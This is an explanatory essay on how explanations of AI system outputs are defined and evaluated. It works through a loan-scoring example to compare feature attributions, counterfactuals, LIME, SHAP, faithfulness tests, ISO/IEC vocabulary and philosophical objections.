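# Defining and evaluating explanations of AI system outputs

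## What is an AI system doing when it explains an output?

An explanation of an AI system's output is information, meant for a person, about why or how the system produced that output. The output being explained, called the main output to distinguish it from the explanation, is whatever the system produces to fulfil its task, such as a decision, a score, a recommendation, an image or a passage of text. Explanations also take different forms, such as a sentence, a list of weighted factors, a highlighted patch of an image or a comparable case. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing explanations.

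Researchers study how to explain AI outputs because many AI systems learn their own way of getting from input to output, and what they learn can consist of millions of interacting numbers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both models too complicated for any human to comprehend and models whose owners keep them secret. Lenders, hospitals and courts use both kinds, and the people affected often want to know how those decisions were reached.

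### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, and lends at a score of 20 or more:

score = 10 × monthly income in thousands of dollars − 5 × missed payments

An applicant who earns $2,500 a month and has missed two payments scores 25 − 10 = 15, and the bank refuses the loan.

| Applicant | Monthly income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
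| The refused applicant | $2,500 | 2 | 15 | Refusal |
| A reference applicant | $3,000 | 0 | 30 | Approval |
| A similar applicant | $2,600 | 1 | 21 | Approval |

One way to explain the refusal is a feature attribution, which gives the amount each input contributed to the output, compared with a reference case. The reference applicant scores 15 points more than this applicant. The $500 gap in income therefore contributes −5 points, and the two missed payments contribute −10. A different reference would change the attribution. Compared with someone who has $4,000 a month and one missed payment, and who scores 35, income contributes −15 and missed payments −5. Income now has the larger share instead of missed payments, although the applicant and the formula are the same.

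A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who is told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered one at £45,000. For the bank's formula, two simple counterfactuals are that the score would have been 20 with one fewer missed payment or with an income of $3,000. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the input as little as possible, but they leave open how to measure the size of a change, such as whether one missed payment is a smaller change than $500 a month. They also allow that several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, since it matters whether the person can act on them. For example,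 an applicant may find better-paid work but can't undo a payment missed last year.

The bank could instead point to the similar applicant in the table, who got the loan. Explanation by example is common in medical imaging. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes a tool that explains a classifier's decision about a possible collapsed lung by showing the radiologist other scans, chosen to teach the reason for it. The weakness of explaining by example is that the reader has to work out which difference mattered. The similar applicant earned $100 more and had missed one payment fewer, and a reader could easily think the $100 made the difference. But an applicant earning $2,600 with two missed payments would have scored 16 and still been refused.

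Last, the bank could send a written reason: "Your missed payments and your income brought your score below our minimum." This is true, and most people would find it the easiest of the four to read. It is also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing, because a clerk, a template or a language model could have produced it, and the wording does not show whether it has any connection with the formula. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit-scoring case in which the explanation cites "employment stability", and the applicant has no means of telling that the model does not use this factor.

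All four are local explanations, meaning each concerns a single decision. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. In this case, the formula is a global explanation, because it shows that every extra $1,000 of income adds 10 points and every missed payment subtracts 5. The formula is also an inherently interpretable model, because its intended reader can follow it directly. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such a model also supplies local explanations, since anyone can work through a particular case step by step. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states more strongly that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

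### When nobody can read the formula

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a black box. Anyone who wants an explanation must then produce one by analysing the trained model. This is called post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, and two of the best-known produce feature attributions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, here the applicant's file, and records the hidden model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to those results, giving more influence to copies closer to the real file. The simple model's feature weights are the attribution.

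SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, starts from the model's average output and adds the applicant's features one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, so SHAP averages its contribution over every possible order. The averaging rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players.

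A reader can check SHAP by hand with the loan formula, using the reference applicant in place of the average. The reference applicant's score is 30. Substituting the real income lowers it to 25, and then substituting the missed payments lowers it to 15. In the opposite order, the score drops from 30 to 20 and then to 15. In both orders, income lowers the score by 5 points and missed payments lower it by 10, the same attribution as before. Lundberg and Lee show that, for any weighted sum of independent features, each feature's share is its weight times its difference from its average.

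The result changes if we explain the decision instead of the score, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The reference applicant would score 25 with only the lower income and exactly 20 with only the two missed payments, so the bank would approve the loan in both cases. Whichever change is made second therefore turns the approval into a refusal, and averaging over both orders gives each feature −½. It is correct to say both that missed payments contribute twice as much as income to the low score and that the two contribute equally to the refusal.

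Real models have many more features, and the number of combinations doubles with each one, so SHAP usually relies on approximations. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case with different random seeds can produce different sets of important features. With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for an explanation that matches the model near the case being explained. They accept that if the model is highly nonlinear even there, no weighted sum may describe it well.

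These problems all concern faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the system reached its output. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. A simplified stand-in that agrees with the model 90% of the time misrepresents it the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which cases those are. The argument is strongest against stand-ins for a whole model. The counterfactual "with $3,000 you would have got the loan" makes a much smaller claim, which is exactly true of the bank's formula but leaves out nearly everything else about it.

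A stand-in can also match every output and still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a stand-in that used race could predict the model's outputs quite well even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. The simple model can't establish that, though COMPAS may still be unfair. Researchers have since devised tests of faithfulness, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

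Rudin recommends against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. The case for simpler models is strongest when the data are tables with meaningful columns, as they are here and in most loan applications. Rudin grants that deep learning has greatly improved performance on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

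### Who receives the explanation

The bank's refusal could interest at least four people, and they would not all want the same thing.

A model's developer wants to find its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly. LIME then showed a problem that the accuracy figure had not revealed, which was that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

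A decision-maker, such as a loan officer who can overrule the score, wants to know whether to rely on it this time. That depends partly on what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know that they need to. A loan officer who knows that the formula uses only income and missed payments can ask whether the applicant missed those payments while in hospital.

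Wachter and colleagues list three aims of an explanation for the affected person: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would change the result in future. The four explanations serve these aims unequally. The $3,000 counterfactual gives the applicant a goal to work towards. But the attribution or the letter is more useful to an applicant who has missed only one payment, because both show that missed payments counted in the decision, and the bank's record of them may be wrong.

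An auditor or regulator cares less about any one applicant than about whether the pattern of decisions across all applicants is lawful. A set of true local explanations can mislead them about that pattern. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman which changes in income, job tenure and loan size would have brought approval, but withholds the counterfactual that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. The lender also has its own interests, since even an honest counterfactual reveals where its threshold lies, which it may regard as a trade secret.

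### From MYCIN to DARPA

People have wanted explanations from AI systems for almost as long as they have used them for expert advice. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules gathered from specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realized that showing the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. By 1975 the command had developed into two, WHY and HOW.

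*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program lists three facts already established about the organism and then the rule it is trying: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. When the physician asks HOW the program established one of those facts, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

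MYCIN's explanations were nearly faithful by construction, because it displayed the rules it was applying and kept a record of each step. They still disappointed people. The retrospective reports that MYCIN contained no information about why its rules were true, which made it poorly suited to teaching, and that it often misinterpreted what users were asking.

Machine learning then replaced systems built on readable rules. Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these early systems proved too brittle for the real world, and that the learned models performed far better but were opaque. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, responded by launching a four-year programme in which eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha held that explanations should be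 judged by how they help users, through experiments measuring users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. By Turek's count, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) organised its literature review around the question "What makes for a good explanation?" Martens and colleagues (2025) still called the problem ill-defined, because the answer varies with the recipient, the purpose and the setting. It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. The bank's formula, its score of 15 and its letter to the applicant all help someone to understand the refusal, but they may not all be explanations, and the system may not have explained anything until it produces something besides the refusal.

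## Why define an explanation as a separate output?

The separate-output definition treats an explanation as an additional output that describes the main output or adds to it. In the loan example, the refusal is the main output, and the attribution, the counterfactual, the similar applicant and the letter are four possible explanations of it. The score of 15 is the main output if the system's task is to score applicants. If the task is to decide on applications, a score that arrives with the refusal helps explain it.

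The simplest reason to separate an explanation from the output it explains is that either can change without the other. The bank can refuse the loan without sending a letter, or replace the letter with a counterfactual without changing the refusal. Either can also be right when the other is wrong. The bank may refuse someone who would have repaid, but accurately report how its formula led to the refusal. It may also correctly refuse a bad risk but cite "employment stability", which its model never uses. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish decision accuracy, whether the system's judgement is correct, from explanation accuracy, their term for faithfulness.

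Defining an explanation as a separate output also gives researchers something to measure. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reports that the lack of a definitive, operational definition, one that specifies what to observe, is still a significant challenge for the field. Treating the explanation as a separate output partly meets that need, because researchers can remove the explanation or compare it with what the system does.

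### From a decision to its explanation

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a vocabulary for explanations of AI system outputs in technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). INCITS, a US standards body, adopted the specification unchanged (INCITS, 2026). The vocabulary builds up to its definition of an explanation in stages.

The specification first defines the system's main output, which it calls the *decision* even when the output is a sentence or an image. The options the system chooses among are *outcomes*. For the bank, these are approval and refusal.

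*Output* is a wider term that includes every decision. It covers any information the system returns when it processes an input, and a note to the definition includes information that accompanies a decision in order to explain it. This note is the closest the specification comes to defining an explanation as a separate output.

A *rationale* is the information, or the analysis of that information, on which the system bases its decisions. The rationale for a single decision consists of one or more causes that affected it. The rationale for the refusal is that the formula turned an income of $2,500 and two missed payments into a score below 20.

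A *justification* is information or analysis sufficient for choosing that decision over the other outcomes, whether or not it actually affected the system. Suppose the bank has a policy against lending to anyone with two missed payments, but its black-box software doesn't use that policy. The policy and the applicant's two missed payments would justify the refusal, even if the software had based it on the applicant's postcode.

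An *explanation* is the result of expressing a rationale or a justification "in a way that humans can understand". The formula led to the refusal whether or not anyone wrote to the applicant, so the rationale existed before any explanation did. The bank's letter only expresses that rationale, and it may do so incompletely or incorrectly.

An *interpretation* is what results when a person understands a rationale or justification. It can come from an explanation or "directly from observation without an explicit act of expression". A loan officer who reads the formula and understands it has an interpretation, even though nobody has explained anything. The specification can therefore accommodate inherently interpretable models without calling the model itself an explanation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) similarly distinguishes an explainable model, which allows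 for an explanation, from an explained one, which has a verified explanation.

The specification lists "rationale generation as auxiliary output" among its methods. In machine learning, an auxiliary output is one that a model produces in addition to its main output. The bank could train a single model to return both a decision and a sentence giving the reasons for it. These would still be two outputs, so defining an explanation as a separate output doesn't require two systems.

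However, the specification does not fully adopt the separate-output definition, because it leaves open who has to do the expressing. An analyst who runs SHAP on the bank's model and writes up the result has produced an explanation in ISO/IEC's sense, even though the bank's system returned only a refusal. The separate-output definition covers this case only if the "system" includes the analyst's tools.

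### Other definitions

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". They use "output" to mean only the result of the system's task or the action it takes, which ISO/IEC calls a decision. "Process" includes the system's design, documentation and information about its data, so a note on where the bank got its past loan records could also be an explanation.

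This definition is deliberately broad, so an explanation need not be correct, informative or intelligible to satisfy it. A researcher can therefore count the letter about employment stability as a bad explanation. ISO/IEC's definition is stricter. A printout that no human can understand does not meet it, and the letter does not express a rationale, because the model never used employment stability. The letter could qualify only as a justification, if unstable employment were enough to warrant a refusal.

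In medicine, a panel of experts asked for an explanation to be defined as a separate output after seeing a definition that didn't make this distinction. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, ran a Delphi study, which seeks agreement among experts over successive rounds of questions. The 39 participants were clinicians, AI developers and people who study explanation, such as psychologists and philosophers. In the first round they rated fragments of published definitions, and many objected that no single definition could serve every user and purpose. In the second round the researchers proposed that an explanation is "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". Of those who answered, 69% rated their agreement at 5 or 6 out of 7.

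One participant commented that this wording seemed to make no distinction between the prediction and the explanation. That is true, since a bare refusal may also help a loan officer. Another wanted the definition to say that an explanation is often an additional output or an extension of the AI's output. The researchers' final definition calls an explanation a tool for giving the user insights into how the model works and why it produced this output. They define "tool" as an additional component or extension of the AI. This is modest evidence of agreement, because the researchers wrote the final definition after the last round and the panel never rated it. The panel also included no patients, and none of the 17 regulators invited replied.

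*Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Das and Rad, 2020), a survey of methods for neural networks, defines an explanation as "additional meta information" that describes how relevant the input's features are to the output. Either the model itself or an external algorithm may generate it. The survey also defines it mathematically: if the input consists of *d* numbers, the explanation is generally another *d* numbers, one for the relevance of each. The bank's input has two numbers, an income of 2.5 thousand dollars and 2 missed payments, and the attribution also has two, −5 and −10. For an image, the explanation is a map of the same size as the picture. This definition is precise, but it fits feature attributions much better than it fits the similar applicant or the letter.

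*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) uses a definition with an extra step, in which an explanation is the output of an interpretation function applied to a piece of evidence. With the loan formula, the evidence could be the weights, 10 and −5. The function could multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant and the reference applicant on that input, and the explanation would be −5 and −10. Under this definition, an explanation is a separate output even when the model is easy to read, because someone still has to derive it from the model.

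### Checking an explainer against the system

The systems that produce the two outputs can also be separated. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that regulators should treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues base their argument on what the law requires of people. A court that wants someone to explain a decision asks which factors affected it, and perhaps whether changing one of them would have changed the result. It does not ask how signals travelled through the person's neurons. They infer that explaining an AI system's decision does not require tracing the flow of bits through the system either. A separate program can change the inputs and observe the outputs without examining the system's internals.

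In their scheme, the AI system takes an input *x* and produces a prediction *ŷ* (read "y-hat"), which its designer wants to match the true answer, *y*. The explanation system produces a human-readable rule that takes the same *x* and makes its own prediction, *ỹ* ("y-tilde"). The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for this input and for slight changes to it. The rule is therefore meant to match the AI system's output, even when that output is wrong. If the bank's model wrongly refuses a good borrower, a faithful rule must predict the refusal.

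For the refused applicant, *x* is an income of $2,500 and two missed payments, and *ŷ* is a refusal. Consider two possible rules:

- Rule A: refuse if income is below $3,000, and otherwise approve.
- Rule B: refuse if income is below $3,000 and there are at least two missed payments, and otherwise approve.

Both predict the refusal correctly. The differences appear when the inputs change.

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Bank's decision (*ŷ*) | Rule A (*ỹ*) | Rule B (*ỹ*) |
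|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 (actual) | 2 (actual) | 15 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| $3,000 | 2 | 20 | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| $2,500 | 1 | 20 | Approval | Refusal | Approval |
| $2,500 | 3 | 10 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| $3,000 | 3 | 15 | Refusal | Approval | Approval |

Rule A matches the bank's decisions in three of the five cases and Rule B in four. An applicant might infer Rule A from the counterfactual "with $3,000 you would have got the loan". The counterfactual is true, but it holds only for someone with two missed payments, and Rule A applies it to everyone.

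The result depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester changed only the income, Rule A would match every time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues do not specify how large the changes should be, but they expect an explanation to hold only in related situations. An explanation about an elderly, frail patient may have to hold for a similar patient who is less frail, but not for a young cancer patient. For the bank, a rule that works for every applicant is to refuse anyone who earns less than $2,000 plus $500 for each missed payment, which is the bank's own formula rearranged.

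Changing the inputs can catch the kind of mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica. If the tester changes only race, the prediction can change for a stand-in that uses race but not for a model that ignores it.

The check still compares only inputs and outputs. The bank's software could make the same decisions by looking each applicant up in a list of approved combinations instead of calculating a score. Rules A and B would then do as well as before, but a letter that mentioned a score would be false. ISO/IEC has a separate term, behavioural accuracy, for the match between the decisions an explanation leads to and those the system makes. Kyrimi and colleagues, by contrast, call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately matches the system's mapping from inputs to outputs, and 84% of their participants rated this as important. For Doshi-Velez and colleagues, such a match is enough for legal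 purposes. If changing only an applicant's race changes the decision, then race affected the decision, whatever the mechanism.

This check also works only on explanations that make predictions, so a vague explanation can't fail it. For example, "Your missed payments and your income brought your score below our minimum" does not state how much each factor counts, so it yields no *ỹ* for an applicant with one missed payment.

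### What separation makes possible

Defining an explanation as a separate output lets researchers test its effect in controlled experiments. For example, they can randomly assign some loan officers to see only the bank's recommendation and others to see the same recommendation with an attribution. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is then an effect of the attribution. Comparing officers who saw an explained recommendation with officers who had no AI would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation.

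Separating the explanation from the decision also lets auditors measure how often explanations are faithful. An auditor could run the check on 1,000 past applications and might find that the explainer matched the bank's model in 930 of them. Rudin objects that users cannot tell which cases a stand-in gets wrong, but an auditor can, because the check identifies each failure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require faithful explanations in a set proportion of cases or in certain contexts, so the system could use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. However, a lender could meet a 95% requirement while giving unfaithful explanations to every member of a group that makes up 4% of its applicants.

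Since the check requires only inputs and outputs, an outside auditor can do it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect that this separation could create industries that specialise in explanation systems. But outsiders would still need the operator's help. AI systems do not automatically record their decisions, so the operator has to store enough data for someone to reconstruct and probe a decision later. The operator may also have to collect sensitive information that the system itself does not use. Without applicants' ages, for example, an auditor cannot find out whether a combination of other inputs acts as a proxy for age. Some test inputs are also hard to construct. To test whether a security system that reads faces discriminates by gender, the auditor needs a second face that is similar in every way except gender.

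An operator can allow all this without publishing its model, which protects its trade secrets. But Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together could expose what one would not. Suppose the bank tells three refused applicants what income they would have needed for approval. The figure is $3,000 for the applicant with two missed payments, $2,500 for the applicant with one and $2,000 for the applicant with none. If the three compare letters, they can guess the bank's whole rule for approving loans, which is a minimum income of $2,000 plus $500 for each missed payment.

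### Describing an output and adding to it

Under the separate-output definition, an explanation can describe how the system reached its output, as the attribution does, or add new evidence that helps a person judge the output, such as a source or a similar case. For example, the bank could attach its repayment records for past borrowers who scored about 15. Those records would help a loan officer decide whether the refusal was sensible, even though the formula never used them.

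The same item can describe how one system reached its output but only supplement the output of another. If a classifier decides by comparing each new applicant with past ones, showing the most similar past applicant describes part of that process. The bank's formula doesn't compare applicants, so the similar applicant is extra evidence. Similarly, a cited document describes how a system reached its answer if the system drew the answer from it, and supplements the answer if the system found the document afterwards.

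A description needs to be tested for faithfulness, and new evidence for truth and relevance. A doctor checking a diagnosis can use a sound medical source even if the system never consulted it, but such a source wouldn't help an auditor find out whether race affected a loan decision. However, the ISO/IEC specification allows descriptions for end users to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings, for instance by picking out inputs that the user can change.

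ISO/IEC's distinction between rationale and justification is similar to this one but differs in several ways. Expressing a rationale means describing how the output arose, while expressing a justification often means giving reasons that the system did not use.

Unlike a justification, new evidence need not be sufficient for the decision. For example, the fact that a similar applicant got a loan is not sufficient grounds for refusing this one. New evidence can even count against the main output, as it would if most past borrowers who scored about 15 had repaid, and then it cannot justify that output. In Kyrimi and colleagues' panel, 66% rated presenting evidence to support or refute human judgements as an important attribute of explanations.

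A justification may also contain no new evidence. If a black box refused the applicant because of a postcode, the bank could still justify the refusal by citing its lending policy and the two missed payments in the same file. The missed payments were already part of the input, and citing them does not describe what the system did.

One statement can be both a rationale and a justification. "Your score was 15 and we require 20" gives the actual cause of the refusal, and that cause is sufficient for refusal under the bank's rule.

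Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, makes a distinction similar to ISO/IEC's but uses the term "explanation" for only one side of it. For Molina, an explanation lets the user understand what the system relied on to produce its result. Defending the result as correct is a different ability, called argumentation. The definitions therefore disagree about whether new evidence can be an explanation.

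| Definition | What an explanation is | Can it consist of new evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | A rationale or justification in understandable form | Yes, if the evidence is sufficient for the decision |
| Phillips and colleagues | Evidence, support or reasoning about an output or process | Yes |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | A tool that gives insights into how the model works and why it produced this output | Unclear |
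| Das and Rad | Additional information about the relevance of the input's features | No |
| Doshi-Velez and colleagues | A readable description of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a conclusion | No |
| Molina | A description of what the system relied on | No |

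## What are the objections to that definition?

Critics object to the separate-output definition on four main grounds. Some hold that explaining is something people do with one another, so no text is an explanation in itself. Others hold that a model simple enough to read needs no further explanation. A third objection is that the definition allows empty or false text to count as an explanation, and a fourth is that a neural network contains explanations of its behaviour before anyone writes one down. Few of these critics mention the definition by name, but their views all conflict with it.

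### Explaining as an exchange

Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, write that being an explanation is "not a property of statements, it is an interaction". For them, what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. They list ten questions that can lead someone to want an explanation, including "Why didn't it do z?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" The bank's $3,000 counterfactual answers an applicant's question about what would have changed the result, but not a new loan officer's question about what to do when a score looks wrong.

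Psychologists and philosophers held similar views long before, and in 2019 Miller surveyed their work for AI researchers. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) recounts that one definition Miller cites treats an explanation as only "an assignment of causal responsibility". In 1990, Hilton thought that explaining also requires an exchange between two parties. A loan officer who works out privately that the missed payments caused the refusal has attributed a cause, but to explain the refusal, the officer has to tell someone, and that person decides whether the answer is good enough.

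The philosopher Peter Achinstein made the speaker's intention part of explaining. According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021), his theory, first published in 1983, treats explanation as an illocutionary act, something a person does by speaking, such as promising or warning. The speaker intends to give someone new understanding by correctly answering a question. On Sovrano and Vitali's reading, filling in a template does not qualify because it lacks this intention. The bank's letter would therefore explain the refusal if a clerk wrote it to help the applicant understand, but not if software inserted two figures into a form, even if the two letters were identical.

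However, "explanation", like "translation", can mean either an activity or its product. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, finds this double meaning across philosophy, cognitive science and social psychology. The separate-output definition is about the product. Someone can believe that only people can translate well and still ask whether a particular translation is accurate.

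*In Terms of Explainability* combines the two meanings. It describes explaining as a social process in which information passes back and forth until it meets the need for an explanation. It then defines a single explanation as a "contribution to understanding" for a representative member of a target group, taking the quoted phrase from earlier work by Chazette. A conversation can therefore contain many explanations. A physician who typed WHY and then HOW into MYCIN received two, both separate from the program's medical advice. Hoffman and colleagues also treat explanations as products when they measure them. They provide a checklist for independent researchers to judge an explanation out of context, and a separate scale for users who have worked with the system.

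This objection shows that the definition is incomplete, but doesn't refute it. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) holds that a system is explainable only with respect to a particular thing to be explained and a particular target group. An attribution of −5 and −10 may explain the refusal to a loan officer but not to the applicant. Anyone who calls it an explanation should therefore be able to say what question it answers and who it is for.

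The person need not have asked the question, though. Sovrano and Vitali give the example of a university lecture, where students may know too little at the start to ask anything. They suggest that the lecturer's overview answers questions that nearly everyone has, such as why, how and what for. Similarly, a refusal letter can give reasons before the applicant asks for them.

Researchers who think of explanations only as products may also neglect the exchange with the user. Sovrano and Vitali took IBM's demonstration credit approval system, which gave fixed explanations, and added overviews that users could explore. In a study with more than 100 participants, the extended version was more effective (p = 0.036, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 4% of the time if the versions were equally effective). The study did not separate the benefit of choosing what to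 read from that of having the overviews. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 34 explanation systems, which found that adapting to the user interactively contributed most to users' understanding but was the least used approach.

### What the listener already believes

If an explanation is for someone, its quality should depend on what that person already believes. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start their definition from counterfactuals, but argue that it must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact the explanation could offer.

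Suppose two applicants under the loan formula each earn $2,500 and have two missed payments on file. One knows about the missed payments but thinks the bank has recorded an income of $3,000. The other knows the bank has the right income but believes the payment record is clean. Either an income of $3,000 or one fewer missed payment would have got each of them approved. The first applicant learns more from the counterfactual about income, and the second from the one about missed payments. But a rule that always gives the counterfactual closest to the facts would give both applicants the same one.

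Earlier accounts also made explanation depend on the listener. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) holds that a person needs an explanation of a prediction only when their beliefs did not lead them to expect it. An applicant who knew the formula and the contents of the file could have predicted the refusal, and so would not need an explanation.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, examine an influential version by Halpern and Pearl, who represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A statement explains a fact to that listener if it meets four conditions:

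- The fact is true in every situation the listener considers possible.
- Wherever the statement is true, what it describes is an actual cause of the fact.
- No part of the statement would meet the second condition alone.
- The statement is false in at least one of the situations, so the listener does not already know it.

Suppose an applicant knows the formula and their own income of $2,500, but not how many missed payments the bank has recorded. They can infer from the refusal that there are at least two. The statement "The bank has recorded two missed payments" meets all four conditions, because the applicant also thought three or more were possible.

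Harding and colleagues raise a problem for the last condition. In their example, a house with a thatched roof catches fire after a dry spell. Bob knows about the roof and the weather but not which of them causes fires. If the roof was the cause, the best answer to "Why did the house catch fire?" seems to be "It had a thatched roof", which Bob already knows. Similarly, "You missed two payments" can help an applicant who remembers missing them but doesn't know that the bank counts them. Harding and colleagues consider the reply that the real explanation is the new information about causes that the sentence conveys, but they think this reply leaves the purpose of the other conditions unclear.

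Their own account measures an explanation by how much it improves the listener's choices:

goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward before hearing it

Suppose one of the applicant's two missed payments is a clerical error. Before reapplying, the applicant has time either to get the record corrected or to take on extra shifts worth $300 a month. Correcting the record would raise the score to 25 − 5 = 20, which is enough for the loan, but the shifts would raise it only to 28 − 10 = 18. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, an applicant who chooses at random gets ½ on average.

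An applicant who is told "because of your missed payments" and gets the record corrected will receive the loan, so the explanation's goodness is 1 − ½ = ½. "Because of your income" is also true, since the applicant would have been approved with $500 more. But an applicant who hears that explanation and takes the shifts will be refused again, so its goodness is 0 − ½ = −½. The missed-payments explanation has a goodness of 0 for someone who already meant to correct the record.

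The bank may not know what the applicant plans to do. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener picks one factor to change and wins a point if changing it can reverse the outcome. A good explanation then helps the listener pick well across the situations that might arise.

Mahon and colleagues also argue that good explanations of language models' outputs are difficult to produce. The loan example suggests how both parts of their definition could contribute to this difficulty. The loan formula has two inputs, whereas a prompt may contain thousands of words, and changing any of them might change the answer. *Adequate and fair explanations* makes a similar point about models with hundreds or thousands of features, for which a complete set of counterfactuals could be too large for anyone to understand. Someone has to select the relevant counterfactuals, and selecting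 them by the listener's beliefs requires knowing those beliefs. A bank can guess what most applicants believe about their own finances, but a chatbot's operator would find it much harder to guess what users believe, because strangers ask the chatbot about every subject.

These accounts limit what anyone can conclude from an explanation's text alone, because the same sentence can be very useful to one applicant and useless to another. Most of them are still compatible with the separate-output definition, because they rank possible explanations by their value to a listener. Halpern and Pearl's account conflicts with it more directly, because it doesn't count a fact the listener already knows as an explanation. The thatched roof example is a good reason to doubt that condition.

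### When the model is easy to read

An inherently interpretable model seems to need no second output. Rudin writes that such models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. If so, a bank that publishes its formula has explained its decisions without producing anything more for each one.

Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, object that even an interpretable model needs an additional component, an "explanator", to extract an explanation from it. They define the explanator as a function, *e*, that takes a model and some data and returns an explanation. For an interpretable model *w*, an applicant's data *x* and the model's result *y*, the explanation is *e*(*w*, (*x*, *y*)).

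Burkart and Huber would call the bank's formula a scoring system, a model that weights each feature, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Whether the formula is its own explanation depends on the question. An applicant who asks how the bank scores people needs only the weights, 10 and −5, and the minimum score of 20. Burkart and Huber count reading off the weights as a form of extraction that needs no data. But the explanator would only copy the formula, so it seems more natural to agree with Rudin that the model is the explanation.

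Burkart and Huber are right that answering an applicant's questions requires a further step. To answer "Why was I refused?", someone has to calculate the applicant's score and compare it with the minimum. To find out what income would have been enough, someone has to solve 10 × income − 10 = 20. To work out which input lowered the score more, someone also has to choose a reference applicant, which the formula doesn't include.

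The applicant could do all this alone and so reach what ISO/IEC calls an interpretation, without receiving an explanation. Such cases show that the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand a decision. They do not refute the separate-output definition, because it does not claim that people need an explanation to understand a decision. A regulator who required only that every decision come with an explanation would fault a bank that published its formula but sent refusals without explanations, and would approve of a bank that used a black box but enclosed a letter about employment stability.

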